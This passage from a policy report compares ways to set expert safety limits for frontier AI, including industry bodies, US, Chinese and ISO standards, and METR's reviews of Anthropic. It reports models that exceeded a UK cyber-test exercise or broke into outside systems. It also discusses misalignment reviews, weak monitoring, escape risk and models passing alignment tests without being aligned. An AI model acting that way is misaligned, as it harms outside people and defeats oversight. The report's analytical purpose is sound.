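The White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn gave this account, based on reporting by The Information (李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). Meta and Nvidia signed the voluntary accord about two months later, so they had presumably opposed the proposed public regulator rather than safety commitments as such.

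OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the companies hope to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the labs had first wanted federal oversight.

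李 lists four planned tasks:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- accrediting auditors

The fourth task would partly answer Desai's question, although the audited companies would then control the body that approves their auditors.

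The authority would also write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The founders don't expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round. Some people in the industry fear the standards could become a barrier to competitors, especially open-model developers, who would have little part in writing them.

Scientists would serve as advisers. Candidates under discussion included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, whom 李 describes as a board member of OpenAI's foundation and an adviser to the US government's AI testing centre. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list. Christiano is a respected safety researcher, but if he joined, he would have ties to a developer, to the government's testers and to the body setting the standard. The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy would require him to declare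 those ties, and an AI body could reasonably ask him to stay out of some decisions.

#### How it differs from FINRA

FINRA is private, but its rules generally need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, before they take effect. American courts care a good deal about whether a government agency has the final say, as the telephone-fund case showed. The planned AI authority would have no such agency above it. It probably wouldn't violate the Constitution, because its standards wouldn't be law, but that also means developers could ignore them.

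Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, thinks the task force will probably give the companies implicit approval. In *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, he points to a clause in the accord that encourages the companies to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Clayton oversaw FINRA when he chaired the SEC, so he knows its model well.

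Nguyen warns that nobody will trust six companies that define safety, choose the measurements and judge their own results. He points out that FINRA has thousands of members and an independent board whose public-interest directors can check for capture. He proposes that the AI body also include banks and hospitals that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups. These groups would advise on standards and could object publicly or appeal to a government overseer if the body rejected their advice. This resembles a duty to adopt or explain, except that the companies would do the explaining and the advice would come from groups with a stake in the standards as well as scientists.

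Other critics disagree about how much public control the body needs. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, uses the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. Both objections seem right, because a body that answers to the companies may be too lenient, and one that answers to the president may change its standards with each president. Congress could reduce both risks by giving the power of approval to an agency with clear statutory duties, although the Supreme Court might object if Congress also protected the agency's heads from dismissal.

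### The federal testing centre and bills on evaluators

Christiano advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and helps write voluntary guidelines. It is the closest thing the United States has to an in-house expert body for frontier AI, but it can't stop a developer from releasing a model.

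CAISI's future role is unsettled. 李 reports that some members of the group planning the standards authority doubt CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add to what it does. They haven't agreed on how to divide the work.

The government has had some success in getting early access to models. A June 2026 executive order asks developers for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who attributes the delay in signing it to pushback from industry figures, including the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks. A month may be enough to run existing tests but is probably too short to design new ones for an unexpected capability.

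Bills in Congress have offered different answers to the question of who should evaluate models:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make the Department of Energy run a testing programme. Developers would have to take part before deploying an advanced model, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that refused.
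- The VET AI Act, first introduced in 2024, would instead have the government's standards agency write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators. An advisory committee would recommend criteria for certifying them.
- Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of her FRONTIER Act in November 2026. It would set a federal minimum for AI legislation and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

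The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have civil servants test AI models, while the VET AI Act would leave testing to private firms. Only the VET AI Act has an obvious place for a committee of outside experts. The committee would recommend who is fit to evaluate a model, but not which results should stop a release.

California may act sooner. Hashim and colleagues describe new state proposals for independent monitors inside AI labs and for emergency shutdowns. Most large American developers are based in California, so a state law could have much the same effect as a national one, unless Congress overrides it.

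### China's standards committees

Much of China's detailed guidance for AI developers comes from a national committee on cybersecurity standards, known as TC260. Government agencies supervise its work, and its participants include officials, state research institutes, universities and technology companies. In February 2024 the committee published security requirements for generative AI services, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025.

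The 2024 requirements set a common pass mark, which the European and American arrangements lack. A provider must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should not answer. The requirements are formally only recommendations, but few companies can ignore them, because a company must register with the internet regulator before offering many public AI services, and the regulator expects an assessment along these lines.

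The pass mark applies mostly to a model's answers. The committee's list of 31 risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values" and goes on to discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and privacy violations. These are easier to test than loss of control, because an official can read an answer and decide whether it is acceptable. They also matter more to the state's hold on power. China's example shows that a government can impose a numerical AI standard without waiting for scientific consensus, but also that it may choose numbers for the risks that worry its leaders most.

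Chinese guidance on frontier risks is less precise. In September 2025 official bodies published a second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control and help with weapons but is not binding. Two months earlier, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI had proposed a more detailed framework, with "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. The laboratory trains its own models, so it would be helping to set limits for itself.

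*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report for the China-based World Internet Conference, gives some idea of who takes part in these discussions (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026). Its three leaders work at Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge. The contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax, Chinese state institutes, the British Standards Institution and foreign academics. The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. It is a scholarly assessment and doesn't represent any country's position, so the Chinese government isn't bound by its recommendations.

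### ISO and the network of government institutes

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO and IEC created in 2017. Each participating country has one vote, cast through its national standards body. At the final stage, a standard normally needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against it. Experts write the drafts, but national bodies nominate these experts, and many of them work for companies.

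The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI responsibly, for example by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and reviewing performance. A company can get a certificate for following it. The standard sets no limit on what a model can do, so a certified developer could still release the model that helps 12 in 100 volunteers get into the water plant.

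Such standards can still gain legal weight through trade law, as Codex limits did. A separate WTO agreement, on technical barriers to trade, requires governments to base product regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a weak SC 42 standard could make stricter national AI laws harder to defend.

The network of government AI institutes has technical staff who can test models themselves. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU but not China, launched it in November 2024. In one of their joint tests, members found that small differences in method could noticeably change the results. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

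The network's new name is a fair description of its work. The network can help its members agree on how to run the water-plant test, but it doesn't recommend a pass mark. Most of its scientists work for governments, so they are more independent of developers than of ministers.

Many countries would struggle to use a common test. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting and sharing incidents, or for controlling risk when a model is deployed. Most had institutions but were weaker on technical evaluation and checking compliance.

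### Which arrangement comes closest

| Arrangement | Who drafts | Who adopts | Who may refuse | Where independent scientists have a say |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | 13 independent experts | The Commission and member states judge it adequate | Developers may refuse the code but not the Act | They wrote the text |
| JTC 21 standards | Experts sent by national bodies | National bodies vote, and the Commission publishes the reference | Companies may prove compliance another way | As a minority on the committee |
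| White House Accord | Each company, for its own controls | The same company | Any company | Through the president's advisers, if at all |
| Planned Standards Authority | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | The authority | Probably any company | As advisers |
| Chinese national standards | State-supervised committees | Government agencies | In practice, few companies | As committee members |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Experts sent by national bodies | National bodies vote | Any government or company, unless a law requires the standard | As national nominees |
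| Network of institutes | Government scientists | Each institute | Any member | Mostly as government employees |

The EU Code comes closest to governments adopting an independent expert body's recommendations. People with no stake in any developer wrote it, public authorities approved it, and a company that rejects it must still comply with the law behind it. The process also survived pressure from developers and the United States, though the developers won concessions.

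It falls short mainly because the experts had no lasting mandate and left each developer to set its own limit. The EU could give experts a lasting mandate without a new treaty. The AI Act already requires the AI Office to encourage revision of the code, and the Commission could ask the scientific panel to recommend changes and promise to publish its reasons for rejecting any of them. Setting common limits would be harder because the panel would need better measurements and the Commission would have to enforce the limits against companies whose home government has opposed the code.

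The United States has no public authority willing to adopt a frontier AI safety standard, so even an excellent one written by scientists would bind only the companies that chose to follow it. Chinese regulators can enforce a standard, but an expert who thought it neglected the most dangerous capabilities would have to persuade the officials who decide what the standards committees work on.

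## What an AI expert body would need from developers, and how fast it must work

A body that set limits for frontier AI would first have to find out what the models can do, and in late 2026 developers held most of that information. It would also need experts whose income doesn't depend on those developers, evidence it could check, and computing power for its own tests. It would have to set its limits before the models changed too much for those limits to matter.

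### Reviewing a developer by permission

The non-profit METR has reviewed the safety claims in Anthropic's Risk Reports several times and published the terms of those reviews. The reports argue that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 edition covered the models Anthropic had by 15 July, including its most capable, which only its own staff could use.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the report's argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The review is based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all their conclusions.

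The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which a government relying on that version would have missed.

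The terms have changed from one review to the next:

| METR's work | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do to the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one staff interview, and the model itself for ten business days | Review and edit it |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | The internal Risk Report | Veto or redact it |
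| Study of research speed, November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews over eleven weeks | Redact anything not already public |
| Embedded team, announced October 2026 | Internal tools, from company laptops and offices | Redact set categories, with no veto |

Reviewers' access has not grown steadily. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers had internal documents, written answers and interviews, more than their colleagues had a year later for the misalignment review.

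Of the three studies finished in 2026, the November one had the most access but was the hardest for readers to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the details could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that redactions had affected its findings, but could not show what they covered. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check.

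The embedded team should have better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises METR access like an employee's and compares the team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Six researchers are taking part. They may say publicly whether they think a redaction was justified, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Permitted redactions include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture.

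*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last point is plainly correct. The evidence on independence is mixed. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Beth Barnes, who co-wrote the October review, was also a candidate to advise Anthropic's planned joint standards authority. However, METR took no payment for the November study beyond free use of Anthropic's models, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The study's conclusions were also not flattering to Anthropic.

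A reviewer with no legal power can apparently get a developer to correct a report, at least when the developer invited the review. In May 2026, METR found that an earlier Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and then issued an updated review in anticipation of changes to the report (METR, 2026).

### Who pays AI researchers and where they go to work

An expert body could exclude developers' employees, but company money also reaches universities. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding it could trace at four leading North American universities had received money from large technology companies.

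Graduates have moved towards industry too. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 gives 71 per cent for 2022. These graduates finished before or just as ChatGPT appeared, and the financial incentive to join industry has since become much stronger. In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

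By a very rough calculation, a strict rule would leave 15 of every 100 new PhDs eligible, if 70 join companies and half of the other 30 later take company money. That is still plenty of people, since the UN panel had more than 2,600 applicants for 40 seats. But people who have recently trained a frontier model would be scarce, because almost nobody can do that outside a developer. A body could hire former employees, but it would have to deal with their shares, and with members who hope a developer will hire them next. The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy doesn't cover the mere prospect of a future job, but that prospect matters less in climate science than it would here.

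None of these figures shows that company money changes what AI researchers conclude. Studies of drug trials and medical advisers found a moderate bias in favour of sponsors, and it would be surprising if AI research had no such bias.

### Evidence that only the developer has

The evidence on frontier AI depends on developers more than a count of papers would suggest, because outsiders publish a great deal about models that anyone can use. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with their models against 183 evaluations done after release. The outside evaluations covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously than the developers' reports did, but only developers could give an authoritative account of matters such as training data and infrastructure.

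An expert body would depend on developers most for evidence about unreleased models and behaviour during training, which are also where a safety limit would need to apply first. METR (2026) describes its assessment of Mythos 5.1 as based primarily on what Anthropic told it about the model's capabilities and on background information about earlier models. METR ran only a few tests of its own to complement that material. The UN panel drew criticism for relying similarly on company evidence, although it had no access to unreleased models.

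Two incidents from 2026 show what outside testing can add. In one, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its findings in August, and Anthropic published its analysis in October.

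In the other incident, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test transcripts and in July disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts. Having to collect records for METR led Anthropic to notice them in August, before METR had read the records, and it found a fourth case from the previous January (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

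An expert body would need better ways to measure risk as well as better access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science is not yet advanced enough for the audits of developers now being discussed. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could prove wrong, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model that scores well on an alignment test may only have learned to pass the test. If she is right, an expert body would spend its first years deciding what to measure, and it could do that properly only if it published enough for other scientists to challenge its decisions.

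### Computing power and the two states that have most of it

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States held about 75 per cent of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset, and China about 15 per cent. Companies' share of that total rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, so the exact shares are uncertain, but there is no serious dispute that the United States and China lead.

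An expert body needs far less computing power to test a model than a developer needs to train it. Britain already has a public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, with more than 5,000 advanced chips, though an American company designed them. The larger obstacle is that developers of closed models keep them on their own servers or a cloud provider's, so a body with its own supercomputer would still need permission to test them there.

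The United States could therefore deny an international body cloud services, access to its companies' closed models, and advanced chips, which have been under US export controls since 2022. Losing access to the models would harm the body's work most. The United States voted against the UN panel and has stopped taking part in the IPCC, so it could plausibly refuse to cooperate.

China has less to withhold. It dominates the processing of rare earths, which chipmakers' suppliers need, and in October 2025 it announced broad export controls on them before suspending the new rules the next month. It could also deny inspectors access to its developers' training records. But several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has downloaded them can test the model without permission. An outside body might therefore find these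 models easier to test than American ones, though it could not see how the developers trained them or examine models they had not released.

### Four ways to reduce the dependence

**Legal powers of access** exist in the EU, where the Commission can demand documents and test general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but gives outside scientists no right to test anything. No international body has legal powers of access, and the federal bills that would create such powers in the United States have not passed.

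**Public testing institutes** can find and publish unwelcome results, as Britain's has shown. The British institute has reported funding of about £66 million a year. But it tests unreleased models through voluntary agreements, as its American counterpart does, so a developer that objected to its findings could be slower to share the next model.

**A common pool of money** exists only in a small, voluntary form. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several charities in a fund of just over $10 million for independent safety research. A compulsory levy on AI developers is still a proposal. The sums needed are small by the industry's standards. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. A one-off charge of 0.02 per cent on those commitments would raise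 about $100 million, more than the British institute's yearly budget.

**Rivalry between developers** could help because each has a motive to expose the others' weaknesses. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. The next spring Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger of AI agents escaping control inside the companies. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the four had redacted anything that mattered to its conclusions. It is harder for one company to refuse when its three main rivals have agreed. But rivalry also gives developers their best reason for secrecy, and Anthropic cited it for the redactions in November. Unlike CFC makers arguing about substitutes, AI developers often can't contradict each other without revealing how to make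 a better product.

Legal access would probably make the most difference of the four, because a developer can end any of the voluntary arrangements when it becomes inconvenient.

### Judging who can stop a model

Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed in October 2026 to start with a simpler subject than the models themselves. They want every developer to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the organisation can stop a model's training or release, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
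2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What happens once AI systems develop their successors too quickly for people to check the work?

A developer's answer would count only if it named a responsible person, gave a date, included a number that someone else could measure, and described a stop the developer had used or tested. A developer that had never tested one could say so. An independent body would eventually judge the answers. It would also manage a pooled fund to pay supervisors inside each company, define what counts as a completed review, and hear concerns that a company's managers and board had failed to resolve. As the last step in this escalation, a supervisor could halt specified actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level.

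All of this is still a proposal, and for now the paper asks developers to take only the first step, publishing the answers. A contract would later give the outside supervisor power to stop something, and legislation would make that power last. Like Anthropic, the paper draws on bank supervision, but it points out that bank supervisors don't depend on the bank for their pay and can order it to act. Anthropic's embedded evaluators can only look and publish.

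The plan's main attraction is that a body could judge such answers without seeing trade secrets or settling how to measure danger. It could find out in an afternoon that nobody outside a company can stop a release. But a company might give excellent answers about who can stop a release and still have no idea when to do it. In a related case the paper cites, the Swiss regulator had broad powers and long-standing concerns about Credit Suisse but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. The paper also examines fifty older mechanisms, from referees to stock-exchange trading halts, and finds that almost all began as one small rule. That is encouraging, but the list includes only mechanisms that survived, so it leaves out the small rules that led nowhere.

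### How fast the models change

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. METR's original paper, published in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By January 2026, nine months after the paper, it had grown about sixfold, according to a note on the measure's limitations by METR (2026). That implies a much shorter doubling time:

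9 months ÷ log₂(6) ≈ 3.5 months

According to the note, people often overstate the measure's precision. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for eight hours. Most of the test tasks involve software, so other abilities may grow at different rates.

Progress may have sped up since. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's composite of many benchmarks, the main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the same data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) fairly summarised the result as "around twice as quickly", but a regulator would need to know the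 range.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder. One reason is that a skilled person has to spend about four working weeks on a 160-hour task to calibrate it, so tests take longer to build as models improve.

### One threshold, seven procedures

The invented water plant now faces an AI agent that attacks it without human help. An expert body concludes that such agents become too dangerous to release without special safeguards once they succeed half the time at an attack that would take a skilled person 16 hours. When the body reaches this conclusion, the best model succeeds half the time at attacks that would take that person 2 hours. The threshold is three doublings away (2, 4, 8, 16), so the body has 21 months if this time horizon doubles every seven months and 10.5 months if it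 doubles every three and a half.

The table shows how capable the best model would be if setting the limit took as long as each real procedure did. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Procedure | Period measured | Months | Best model at the end, doubling every 7 months | Best model at the end, doubling every 3.5 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN panel's preliminary report | First meeting, March 2026, to publication, July 2026 | 4 | 3 hours | 4 hours |
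| EU Code of Practice | Opening meeting, autumn 2024, to duties applying, August 2025 | 10 | 5 hours | 14 hours |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Proposal, six months before the June 1990 meeting, to legal force, March 1991 | 15 | 9 hours | 39 hours |
| Uncontested Codex limit | Expert evaluation, January 2026, to likely adoption, July 2027 | 18 | 12 hours | 71 hours |
| ICRP limit for the eye lens | Recommendation, April 2011, to EU deadline for national laws, February 2018 | 82 | 3.4 working years | Off the scale |
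| IPCC sixth assessment | Election of its leaders, October 2015, to final report, March 2023 | 89 | 6.7 working years | Off the scale |
| Contested Codex limit (ractopamine) | Expert advice, 2004, to adoption, July 2012 | About 96 | 13 working years | Off the scale |

The UN panel's and the IPCC's procedures end with an assessment, so the limit would never take effect under them. Codex adoption doesn't change national law either. Of the procedures that produce a binding duty, only the EU's would beat the faster estimate, by about two weeks. This slightly overstates the EU's speed, because it leaves out the years spent on the legislation behind the code.

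Nobody knows whether the trend will last long enough to reach the figures in working years, so they are not forecasts. But the conclusion about the slow procedures doesn't depend on the trend continuing. The ICRP limit would arrive in time only if the horizon took more than 27 months to double, about four times as long as the slower estimate.

Hiring more scientists would have done little to shorten the delays in the table for the eye-lens and ractopamine limits, because those delays are counted from after the experts had given their advice.

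Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has already caused this kind of trouble. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. Its private report put the central estimate just below 2, and one indicator implied 1.97, according to Brinsa. A legal duty that began at exactly 2 would have depended on a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement.

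### Ways to make a limit arrive in time

The simplest remedy is to set the limit well below the danger line. The margin has to cover the growth that happens while the procedure runs:

margin = 2^(length of procedure ÷ doubling time)

With a ten-month procedure and a doubling time of three and a half months, the margin is a factor of about 7, so the body would set its limit at 2.2 hours to protect the 16-hour line. With the 18 months of an uncontested Codex limit, the margin is a factor of about 35 and the limit falls to 27 minutes, well below what models already on sale could do. Early limits are therefore practical only if the procedure is fairly quick.

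Interim limits would shorten the wait. Under American drug law, the government can temporarily ban a new substance on 30 days' notice, for up to two years, with a possible one-year extension, while officials assess it. The WTO's food rules also allow provisional measures when evidence is insufficient. An AI regulator with a similar power could impose the 16-hour limit within a month or two and let it lapse unless the expert body confirmed it. Some interim limits would turn out to be mistaken, and developers would lose sales in the meantime. The expiry date would cap those losses, though governments may find it easier to renew a limit than to admit it was unnecessary.

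The legislature would set the tolerable risk and delegate updates of the test to the expert body. Courts are more likely to accept this narrower kind of delegation. The EU already has something close to it. The Commission can change the computing threshold in the AI Act, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. Even six months is nearly two doublings at the faster rate, but it is much quicker than amending the Act.

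Developers can tighten or loosen their own thresholds faster than any government can. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

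Rosenbacke and colleagues would have developers wait for checks to finish rather than have regulators work faster. Each developer would publish how long a new model took to build, how long an independent team took to check it, and a rule, fixed in advance, for what must be finished before the next step. Under a binding version, the 16-hour limit could not come too late, because governments would bar unchecked models from sale, as they already do with new medicines.

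A rule that made only one developer wait for review would lose it customers to the others, which is why the paper leaves binding consequences to a later contract. The checkers would also be under pressure to finish quickly, since every week of review would cost the developer money. And a rule that applied only to release would miss models that a developer uses internally, such as Anthropic's most capable model in July.
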